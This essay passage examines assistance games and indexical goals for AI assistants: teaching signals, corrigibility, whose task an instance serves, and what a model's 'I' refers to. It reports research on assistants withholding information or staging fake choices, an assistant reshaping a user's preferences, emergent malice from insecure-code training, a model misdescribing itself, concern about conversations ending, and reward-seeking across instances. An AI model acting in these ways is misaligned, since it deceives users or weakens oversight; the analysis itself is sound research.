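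But the argument from coincidence rests on confusing what causes a concern with what the concern is about. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. Evolution favoured this because that thing is usually the gosling's mother, but a gosling that hatches in front of a farmer becomes attached to the farmer. Likewise, people could care about humans *de re* because caring about their own kind helped their ancestors survive, which would not be a coincidence. Many people also care about their dogs, and the *de se* reading does not explain this as it stands.

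Even if the *de se* reading is correct, the conclusion about AI systems does not follow. Let V(w, i) be how well i's kind fares in world w. If i is Hana, V measures how well humans fare. It measures how well machines fare only if someone substitutes Rob for Hana, which repeats the coffee error. With the objective that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, Rob could fully accept the *de se* account of human concern and still work for the good of humans.

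A commenter on the forum post objected that if a program using inverse reinforcement learning watches "human24" trying to get a cookie, it will infer that human24 wants human24 to get a cookie. The program will not acquire the goal of getting a cookie itself unless someone makes a special effort to give it that goal. The commenter conceded that the problem might arise for vaguer plans to "learn human values and then want that".

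The writer doubted that a rational machine could understand human values well enough to serve them and still keep them separate from its own, because it would have to promote values it disagreed with. Human assistants seem to manage this. A waiter who never drinks can recommend a good wine, for example. Rob need not even have competing wishes to set aside.

The writer's claim that a machine has to know *why* people want things is better supported. Suppose Omar's mind came to run on a computer. Whether Hana would still care about him might depend on whether her concern is for humans, for her own kind or for anyone who can suffer. Rob has to distinguish these possibilities to predict what she would want, but it does not have to adopt her point of view. If she turned out to care about anyone who can suffer, and some machines could suffer, serving her values would include caring about those machines.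 This might surprise her, but it would not mean that Rob had misunderstood who "she" referred to.

The writer also pointed out that we often want a machine to act *as* a person would, rather than to want things *for* that person. This is the best point in favour of the argument. Rob has to put itself in Hana's place to learn how to grind coffee or clean up its own spills. If it copied "look after your own kind" in the same way, it would look after machines.

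## Can a machine learn what a person wants without wanting it for itself?

A robot whose only objective is to optimise reward for Hana still has to act while it is unsure what she finds rewarding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as a game between two players on the same side, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world;
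- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants and never changes;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ, and both players know the probabilities. Hana sees both, but Rob sees only the state. At each step they both act, see each other's action, and share the same reward. Rob can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, which might reveal θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards may count for less.

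As long as R refers to Hana by a label, Rob gains nothing by taking her coffee for itself. In the principal–agent models of economics, by contrast, an employee has his own desires, so his employer has to design incentives for him to serve her. Hana and Rob can fall short only because Rob lacks information or they fail to coordinate. Hana therefore has a reason to teach Rob, and Rob has a reason to learn, even if R doesn't explicitly reward either.

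### What Rob has to remember

Hana might spend years giving Rob hints about what she likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Rob can discard the hints as long as it keeps the credences about θ that it formed from them.

In most games with private information, the current state and a player's credences would not be enough to choose an action, because each player would have to consider everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see and tells each of them what to do. The coordinator can give Rob an action, but it has to give Hana a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ, because it does not know which value is correct. When Hana acts, the coordinator can work out which values of θ would have led her to do that and update its credences.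 Those credences contain everything that the past reveals about θ, and the present state contains everything else that matters for the future. Rob can do the same calculation, so it needs only the state and its credences.

The theorem makes the best policies much easier to compute, though computing them can still be very hard. It also assumes that Hana and Rob could agree on their rules before she learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in practice, and do not explain how two players who have agreed on nothing would learn to understand each other.

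### Paperclips and staples

In their worked example of what teaching can achieve, Hana values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items in any combination while Rob watches. Rob then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

Rob will learn nothing more after its turn, so only the mean of its credences about θ affects its choice. If that mean is m, its options have these values:

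| Rob makes | Expected reward | Best if m is |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 90m | above 5/9 |
| 50 of each | 50 | between 4/9 and 5/9 |
| 90 staples | 90(1 − m) | below 4/9 |

Suppose Hana acts as if she were alone. Two paperclips are worth 2θ to her, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1. She will make two paperclips if θ is above 1/2, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. If Rob initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, two paperclips raise its mean estimate of θ to 3/4 and two staples lower it to 1/4. Rob will then make 90 of one kind, and Hana will almost never get the mixture, even if she values the two items nearly equally.

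If θ is 0.49, for instance, two staples from Hana and 90 from Rob are worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. She could instead make one of each, which lowers the value of her own items by 0.02. If Rob interprets this as a sign that she wants a mixture, it will make 50 of each, and the total will be 51. She should send this signal whenever 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). Rob's interpretation is then correct, because its mean estimate of θ after seeing one of each is 1/2.

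Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27. Even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise it only to 69.28, so Hana's signal provides nearly all the gain that knowing θ could.

The example also shows why a robot that only watches an expert may learn slowly. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows where she keeps the spare beans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot had to find rewarding places by itself. As an expert, the program went straight to the best place and stayed there, but as a teacher it also visited other good places. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. The teachers were simulated, so the result does not show how real people would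 teach.

### "I want to do it myself"

Sometimes Hana wants to make the coffee herself. Rob cannot satisfy that wish for her, but an assistance game can represent it because the reward depends on both players' actions as well as on the state. For example, Hana might have either of these sets of preferences:

| What Hana wants | Hana makes the coffee | Rob makes it | Nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
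| To have coffee | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| To make coffee herself | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.7 accounts for the effort of making the coffee. Let q be Rob's credence that she wants to make it herself. If Rob makes the coffee, the expected reward is 1 − q. If Rob leaves it to her, the expected reward is 0.7(1 − q) + q. Rob should therefore make the coffee only if q is below 3/13, or about 23%. If q is higher, Rob can still fill the water tank.

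A reward that depended only on whether Hana has coffee would be the same in the first two columns. A designer could fix this by adding "Hana made it" to the description of the state, but would still have to record who did what. Although the wish is *de se*, Rob can represent it with Hana's label.

Rob could not have learned that Hana wants to make her own coffee by watching her before Rob started work. She made it herself then because nobody else was going to. Rob learns more the first time she turns down its offer to make the coffee, or gets up early to reach the machine first.

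### An assistant that builds houses

For several years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistance game based on the computer game Minecraft, in which the goal is one of more than 10^400 possible house plans. A human player and an assistant can both place and break blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, but only the human sees the plan. A block that brings the structure closer to the plan earns a reward of 1, whoever places it, and a wrong block earns −1.

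A standard method of learning by trial and error failed because the assistant did not know the plan. Most of its early attempts were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

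Laidlaw and colleagues trained and tested assistants with simulated players built from recordings of five people. One simulated player working alone completed 90.0% of a house with 245 actions, not counting moves around the grid. With AssistanceZero, it completed 92.6% with 179 actions, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an assistant trained roughly as developers train chatbots before using ratings, first to predict builders' moves and then to imitate an expert helper. This assistant saved the player only about four actions.

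They then asked people to build the same house repeatedly, alone and with different helpers, in random order after a practice round. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several noticed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it would break the rest of the row.

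Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the trial-and-error assistant only for its own blocks, which made it slightly more useful. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the human from acting so that it could act instead. That would frustrate someone who wanted to build her own house or make her own coffee.

These results show that a program can pursue a goal it has to infer from another player's behaviour, and that real people find the help useful. But the experimenters chose the houses, so they had a complete and correct description of each goal to use in training the assistant. Nobody has such a description of what Hana wants. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a written task that the assistant cannot see, and another judge whether the assistant completed it. They hope this would remove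 the incentive to look helpful that training on people's ratings creates. It would work for Hana only if the simulated users behaved enough like her.

### When Hana and Rob see different things

Hana usually sees less of what Rob is doing than a Minecraft player sees of her assistant. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant that fully shared a person's goals would ever keep information from her. They define interference as choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They found that even an ideal assistant sometimes has reason to interfere.

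In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. Some of them will not work with her other software, but only the assistant can tell which. If it cannot send her a message, it does best to remove those versions from the list. This is interference if we consider only that action. But if she knows that the assistant always removes exactly the versions that will not work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, once we account for what the user knows about the assistant's policy. An assistant that can send her messages does not need to remove anything, provided that sending them has no downside and she understands them.

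In a more troubling example, a user has to choose between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing. The assistant will later choose for her, so it tries to learn whether she would prefer one designed for graphics. It makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and sees which she picks. This can be the assistant's best response if she picks whichever machine looks better to her. The assistant doesn't need this trick if she can tell it what she prefers.

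An assistant may also withhold details because people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The user would learn which setting is better and by how much from a long manual, but only which is better from a short summary. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error, in which people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in value is larger. With the summary, the user compares an average of 4 with 0 and nearly always chooses correctly, for an expected value of about 3.93. With the manual, she often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1, and the expected value falls to about 3.86.

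They also simulated a user choosing among five products. The user knew part of each product's value, and the assistant knew another part for some of the products. When the user chose almost at random, it was best for the assistant to hide four products and so make the choice itself. When the user chose more carefully, hiding many products lost too much useful information. If the assistant had no private information, hiding any product made the result worse.

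Hana might reasonably object to a fake choice between computers, even if it helped Rob serve her. The model can include that objection, since a reward that depends on Rob's actions can penalise him for misleading her, just as it can reward him for letting her make the coffee. But the designer has to allow for such wishes when choosing the possible values of θ. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate credences, although few real users will know the policy.

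### Learning a code together

Emmons and colleagues treat the best policies as given, without asking how two players could find them. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the players have to learn their policies. In each round, Hana has a wish and presses a button. Rob sees the button but not the wish, and responds. Nobody has told Rob what the buttons mean. With ten possible wishes, five buttons and five responses, there are about 30 billion possible pairs of policies for Hana and Rob.

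Their learning procedures earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it would be 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of button presses map to Rob's policies, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T, or 0.01 per round after the same number of rounds. They also prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee a fraction above 63% unless a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is false.

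The guarantee requires more of both players than the original game does. Rob sees the reward after every round, so Hana would have to show it how satisfied she was each time. She also has to work out what a planner controlling both players would do, and then carry out her half of the plan. The result shows that two cooperative learners can develop a good code, but few people would choose their buttons this way.

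A robot that misunderstands its user's choices may leave her no way to correct it, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). In their example, a human and a robot have started a small tower and each have one block left to place. Suppose the human, Hana, wants either a wide shape, with both blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one block at the side and one on top. She places her block first. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

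Suppose Rob expects her to build as if she were alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would put her block at the side. If she wanted the tall one, she would be equally likely to put it at the side or on top. When she puts it at the side, Rob's credence in the wide shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, Rob's credence rises to only 1/3, so Rob puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, Rob puts its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot get the wide shape.

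Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for Rob to think about how Hana would try to influence it. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that would leave Rob in no doubt. Rob can therefore infer from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape. The two researchers prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and each signal can be sent without loss. The paperclip game does not meet the second condition, because Hana loses 0.02 by signalling when θ is 0.49.

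The remedy has a drawback if Hana is not trying to send a signal. Suppose 20% of users want the wide shape and everyone builds as if they were alone. Half of those who want the tall shape will put their block at the side, and Rob will misinterpret them. The average reward is then 1.2, compared with 1.6 if Rob had not treated the block's position as a signal. If everyone did signal, it would be 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. This is true for a user who knows how the robot will interpret a block at the side, since she can get either shape, but a new user may have to learn this by getting the wrong shape.

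### What if Rob changes what Hana wants?

In the original game, θ is fixed, so nothing Rob does can change what Hana wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let her wishes change from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be settled before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if her wishes may depend on earlier rounds. Real assistants probably do influence what people want, because people's tastes respond to what they try and what others tell them.

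*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) illustrates the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later makes such a request, it is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier wish or her present one. In another version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It influences her until she eats unhealthily without guilt, and she ends up approving of what it did. The paper proposes a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, so that researchers can ask which of Alice's changing preferences a given method serves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying the preferences people express is not enough, because a system could do so by shaping what people come to want.

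Having Rob serve the wishes Hana has at one chosen moment does not solve the problem. Serving the wishes she will have at the end gives Rob a reason to change them, while serving the wishes she had at the start means bringing her coffee years after she has come to prefer tea without Rob's influence.

One possible reply is to keep θ fixed but have it include how Hana wants her tastes to develop, and to treat her current taste as part of the state. She might want Rob to respect any taste she acquires by trying things for herself, but not one that Rob talked her into. The theorem about credences would still apply, and Alice's request for the assistant to refuse her later would make sense as a wish of this kind. But Hana may have no settled view about most ways she could change. Rob also cannot find out by asking her afterwards, since a person who has been persuaded will usually say she is glad.

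### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that any reward function could represent what a person values. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common measure. Suppose Hana has two job offers, one near her mother and one with more interesting work, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, an extra 100 euros a year would decide it, but it doesn't. Giving each job a single number can't represent this, so no value of θ is correct. Rob might conclude that the jobs are almost equally good and choose for her, even though she needs more time to think about what matters to her.

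Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks where people will trade one value against another, as with paperclips and staples. They propose that a general assistant should instead aim to be a *good assistant* by standards that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such standards could forbid Rob from manipulating Hana even if she would approve afterwards.

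A defender of assistance games could reply that a good assistant still has to find out whether Hana wants coffee, and that the game describes how to do so. That seems right, and it suggests using the game for particular tasks within the limits of the assistant's role. But then maximising one learned reward is no longer Rob's whole job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also face a problem, because people disagree about what good assistants do. Some employers want their assistant to question a fifth cup of coffee, and others would find that impertinent.

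### Who is the human in the game?

All these models specify from the start which player is the human. The parameter θ is hers by definition, and Rob is always told which actions are hers. Emmons and colleagues mention games with several humans and assistants only as a topic for future work. In an office, Omar might sit down at Hana's bench and make two staples. If Rob attributes them to Hana, it will make 90 more, even if she wanted paperclips.

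Suppose we extend the game so that Rob is also uncertain about who made the staples. It assigns probability c to Hana and 1 − c to Omar, whose choice would reveal nothing about what she wants. Its mean estimate of θ is then c × 1/4 + (1 − c) × 1/2. If c is above 2/9, this estimate is below 4/9 and Rob should make 90 staples. Otherwise it should make 50 of each.

This extension lets Rob doubt whether the person at the bench is Hana, but it still assumes Hana is the person to serve. As in Kosoy's design, Rob would keep serving Hana's wishes even after she made Omar her successor.

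## What does an AI system's "I" refer to, and how does that affect its goals?

Fixing Hana as the human in the game works for a robot with one owner. Suppose instead that Rob is a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, and that a company rents it out as an assistant. Hana, Omar and thousands of strangers are using it at the same time. Each is talking to a separate *instance*, a running copy of the model with its own conversation or task. All the instances have the same *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If the company trained the goal "help Hana" into the weights, the instance talking to Omar would also try to help Hana.

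### One goal for every instance

The company could instead train the model to help "my user". This goal is perspective-relative, and one can write it as a centred function in which the marked individual is an instance:

U(w, i, t) = 1 if the person whom i is serving at t gets the help they want in w, and 0 otherwise.

Every instance has this same function, but how it ranks worlds depends on i. If i is Hana's instance, worlds where she gets help rank higher, and if i is Omar's, worlds where he gets help do. Nobody can fill in the centre in advance for a model with thousands of users, so each instance has to do it itself.

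An AI system may need very little information about which instance it is to act for the right person. Suppose Hana and Omar each open a conversation and type "Order me a coffee." Their two instances have received identical input, so neither can determine which of the two it is, like Lewis's two gods. But each can order through the account that comes with its conversation, and the two coffees will go to the right people. "The person writing to me" is a deictic feature, like "the cup in front of me". It usually picks out one person per conversation, though it would pick out Omar if he borrowed Hana's phone and wrote in her conversation.

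When a task involves other people, an instance also has to distinguish its user's words from another assistant's, or it may speak for the wrong party. And it needs to know which notes are its own. Suppose the instances share a memory, and Hana's instance saves "My user is allergic to nuts." If Omar's instance reads this, it will assume the note is about Omar, so the note should name Hana.

Finally, an instance should know what it can do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that ran a vending machine business. It told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It had identified its customer correctly but was wrong about itself, so anyone who relied on its promise would have waited for a delivery it could not make.

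### What "I" could refer to

Under Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to the speaker when Rob writes "I have ordered your coffee". For a language model, several things could count as the speaker. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that "I" can refer to something here even if we don't regard the system as conscious. It might refer to the underlying model, the running process that produced the text, all the instances the process is running at once, or only the instance serving this user. It might also refer to the model together with the stored state of one conversation, which would still exist while Hana was at lunch and nothing was running.

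The philosopher David Chalmers asks the related question of which of these could be an individual with a mind, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses his candidates. He rejects the model, partly because it is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere. A particular machine running the model is concrete, but one conversation may move between several machines, and it would be odd if Hana got a new partner each time. These problems lead to the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware.

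One conversation can also use two models, for example when a company sends hard questions to a slower model. Chalmers therefore proposes the *thread*, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* prefers the virtual instance even in these cases. If this view is right, the individual who promised Hana a report may not be the one who finishes it, so the successor needs a goal that covers promises it did not make.

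For questions about goals, four candidates matter most:

- *Instance*: this model, running on this conversation.
- *Weights*: the trained model, which is at work in all its conversations.
- *Persona*: the character that the model plays, with its name, manner and values.
- *Model family*: the whole series, including earlier versions, variants and successors.

*The Pando Problem* contrasts the view that each conversation with a model involves a separate individual with the view that all of them involve the same one. The title refers to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share a root system. Whether we count one organism or 47,000 depends on whether we want to fell a tree or study its genes.

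*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies such choices experimentally by training models on five conceptions of themselves, in which "I" refers to the instance, the weights, the model family, a goal, or preferences. Each conception specifies what counts as the same self, what that self survives, and what ends it. The experiment tests whether changing what a model states about itself also changes how it tends to behave, without assuming anything about what else may be going on inside it.

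### Opposite sides of a sale

Suppose Hana wants to sell her espresso machine and Omar wants to buy one. Each asks an instance of Rob to handle it. Whether Hana's instance should regard Omar's assistant as "me" depends on the reading, and also on what Omar is using:

| What "I" refers to | Omar's assistant has the same weights and persona | Same weights, different persona | Newer model in the family, same persona |
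|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Not me | Not me | Not me |
| Weights | Me | Me | Not me |
| Persona | Me | Not me | Me |
| Model family | Me | Me | Me |

Now give Hana's instance the goal "finish my task as well as possible". Hana would accept anything above 100 euros, and Omar would pay up to 200. Omar's final offer is 130, but a dealer who doesn't use Rob has offered 160. If we measure each person's gain against the price at which they would walk away, the options are:

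| Sale | Hana gains | Omar gains | Total for Rob's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Omar for 130 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| To the dealer for 160 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If "my task" means this instance's task, Hana's assistant should sell to the dealer. If "I" refers to the weights, buying a machine for Omar is also "my task". If the assistant counts both tasks equally, it should sell to Omar, which costs Hana 30 euros. It would also have no reason to hide Hana's minimum price from Omar's assistant, since any price between 100 and 200 gives Hana and Omar the same total gain. The persona and family readings lead to the same result whenever they include Omar's assistant. Under the family reading, today's instance could also leave the sale to next year's model and still say that "I" will finish it.

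Hana could reasonably feel betrayed by an assistant that reasoned like this. But an AI system can use "I" broadly without having a broad goal. The partners of a law firm may think of it as one firm and still require each lawyer to fight for her own client. A model could use "I" for its weights and have the goal of helping, in each conversation, the person it is serving there. An instance could also think of itself as a single conversation and still care about other instances, as people care about their siblings. The referent of "I" affects what the goal requires only if the goal uses the word "my" to determine whose task counts. A designer could avoid much of the ambiguity by specifying "the user of this conversation", which is still indexical but refers to the same person on all four readings.

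### The character that a model plays

Marks and colleagues think that users of an AI assistant are mainly interacting with a character. In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict how documents continue. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to model what each of them wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model to give better replies in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". According to the *persona selection model*, post-training mainly refines the language model's idea of one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues readily attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but are warier of attributing them to the language model, which they compare to an author.

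Some of the evidence for the persona account comes from a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests. The model also began to express a wish to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona account explains both results. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a program is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character, whereas someone who adds them on request is only following instructions.

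Another experiment shows how a model can apply a fact about somebody to itself. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The information about Pangolin affected its replies only once it took on Pangolin's role. Perry's shopper similarly knew that someone was making a mess, and changed his behaviour when he realised he was that person.

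Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside models that occur when a model processes text about sarcastic or secretive people. Adding these patterns while the Assistant is replying makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. This suggests that the model represents the Assistant with the same concepts it uses for other characters.

The account explains where an assistant's traits may come from, but it doesn't settle how many users "my user" covers. When two theatres stage *Hamlet* on the same evening, each Hamlet wants revenge on the Claudius in his own theatre. The Assistant may likewise be a role in which "my user" refers to a different person in each conversation. Or it may be a single individual with one set of interests across all its conversations, and "my user" may cover everyone it talks to. A model could learn either idea from its training, and texts that refer to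 an AI system by one name, as though it were one person, may encourage the second.

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the same ideas, raises two doubts. Post-training may also give a system goals that don't belong to any character, and longer post-training may make future systems less like characters. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. On one, the language model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulated person and has no goals of its own. If the alien view were correct, "I" in Rob's messages might still refer to the Assistant, but the Assistant's goals would not be enough to predict what Rob did.

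### What models recognise as themselves

A model's preference for the identity it has may tell us more about its prompt than about what its "I" refers to. *The Artificial Self* (2026) tested how stable such preferences are by asking a range of models to rate switching from one identity to another. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, gave models self-contradictory identities in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. It found that models can stably prefer an incoherent identity even when they could switch to a coherent one. Earlier models may have missed the contradictions, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

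Other researchers have tested what models can recognise about themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) reviews several of these tests, which used models that are now old. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues showed models several answers to a security question and asked them to pick out their own. The models could not do so consistently and seemed to choose whichever answer was best. Chen and colleagues tested whether models understood more broadly that they were AIs with a certain history, and found that four of 48 did. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to make risky economic decisions accurately described themselves as risk-takers, though the training data contained no such description.

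These abilities would not be enough for an instance that had to protect Hana's interests. Her instance and Omar's write in the same style, so neither could identify its own offers by style alone. Each would need a record of its own conversation to do that.

### Games against oneself

Long and Teplica's own experiment asked whether models cooperate differently when they believe they are playing against themselves. They used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. A player that contributes C points, when the two contributions add up to T, therefore gets

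(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

Each point contributed lowers the contributor's score by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 0.8. If both players contribute everything, they get 16 each, compared with 10 each if they contribute nothing. A player that cares only about its own points and takes the other's choice as given should contribute nothing. A player that regards the other as part of itself and wants the highest combined total should contribute everything. However, a player that cares only about its own points should also contribute everything if it follows evidential decision theory and knows that its opponent is an exact copy. An increase in cooperation alone would therefore not show that a model has a broader idea of itself.

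In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Long and Teplica told each model to prioritise collective welfare, to prioritise its own payoff, or only the rules. They ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of instructions. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent". In the other, it gave the name of the model reading the prompt, which was a lie, since no model was really playing against itself. Using the model's own name changed average contributions per round as follows:

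| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: collective welfare | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Study 1: own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Study 2: collective welfare | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Study 2: own payoff | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

In Study 1, selfish players became more generous, as they would if they cared about their copies or expected them to choose as they did. But players with the collective instruction became less generous, which neither explanation predicts. Long and Teplica suspect that models respond to the idea of an equally capable opponent, which a few mentioned in their reasoning.

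The effects were much smaller in Study 2, and some reversed. Long and Teplica had reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing, and stopped asking them to explain their moves in advance. They made these changes at once, so we cannot tell which mattered. In each of these two studies, only five or six of the nine combinations of instructions gave statistically significant differences.

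In Study 3, models actually played against themselves, in groups of four instances with the same instructions, for 50 games per condition. When the prompt gave the model's own name, Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round, the opposite of its response in Study 1. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the 12 comparisons were significant.

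The wording of the prompts makes all these results hard to interpret. Long and Teplica told Claude Sonnet 4 that it would play with "Claude Sonnet 4" rather than with "itself". The model would take this to mean itself only if it believed it was Claude Sonnet 4. In one comment they quote, it took the name as a sign that it was facing another AI instead of a human. No prompt named a different model, so some of the effect may come from giving the opponent any name at all. The experiment shows that a name in a prompt can change how models cooperate, but it is weak evidence about what they regard as themselves.

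### One episode or every instance?

A prompt may affect a model's idea of itself for one game, but training could have a more lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Each attempt is called an *episode*. If this produces a system that wants reward for itself, it might want reward only in its current episode, or it might want every instance with the same weights to get as much reward as possible. In 2026, researchers disagreed about which is more likely.

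Some people expect the narrower goal because instances can compete or otherwise affect one another's rewards during training. Suppose two instances are writing parts of the same program, and one of them can give up 1 point on its own part to raise the other's score by 3. (Hana's successor A faced the same choice after copying.) Scoring each part separately will discourage this kind of help, but developers have a reason to do it because separate scores show more precisely which actions worked. Thinking about other episodes also takes time that could go into the present task. Since the two goals differ mainly in what counts as "self", a small change to the model might turn the broader one into the narrower one.

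The same researchers accept that a broad idea of the self may come first. Texts about AI often describe a model as a single thing with one name, and developers try to give it a consistent character. If episodes never affect one another, a system loses nothing by caring about all of them, so training may leave the broader goal in place. But Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the instance. For near-future systems that seek reward, the researchers tentatively put 55% credence on the narrower goal and 45% on broader ones. These numbers are their opinion, and they say the answer isn't obvious.

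In reply to a similar argument for narrow goals, the AI safety researcher Alex Meinke finds the point about competing instances plausible, but objects that pre-training might just as well favour goals about something in the wider world as goals about the present episode. He also cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to value reward tried to make reward easier for its future instances to get, though he considers this only mild evidence.

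Meinke also objects that developers often train a model to divide a long task. The model may send parts to copies of itself, or continue from a summary when the conversation becomes too long to process at once. This gives it a reason to identify with the other instances. Meinke expects current training to include substantially more of such work than of competition between instances.

Both sides' arguments depend on which actions share a reward, and these need not be the actions of one instance. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes a model that plays the red, blue and green players in a single game. If training updates each player's moves only according to that player's score, one running model will have three sets of incentives. Conversely, two instances could work on separate parts of a maths problem and get the same reward if their combined answer is correct.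 Developers could even reward two companies' models as a single player. How widely a system's concern extends may therefore depend more on how developers assign rewards than on how many copies are running.

But researchers cannot tell from training on divided work alone whether a system cares about its other instances or about the user they all serve. If Hana's instance sends five copies to plan different parts of her holiday, they should cooperate either way, as the two Robs did when both wanted Hana to have coffee. Training through competition could likewise teach an instance to seek its own reward or to be loyal to its own user. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by having instances with the same weights work for people whose interests conflict. In the sale of the espresso machine, an instance that wanted only to help Hana would take the dealer's 160 euros, even if it used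 "I" for every copy of Rob.

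## Do AI agents stay on the side of the person they represent?

Suppose Hana's instance, whose only goal is to help Hana, sells her espresso machine to Omar for 105 euros when he would have paid 190. At least three things could have gone wrong:

- *It lost track of whom it was serving.* Partway through the negotiation, it began to argue for a price that suited Omar.
- *It misjudged what she wanted.* It thought she was desperate to clear the counter and did not mind about the price.
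- *It bargained badly.* It tried to get her as much as possible but gave in too soon.

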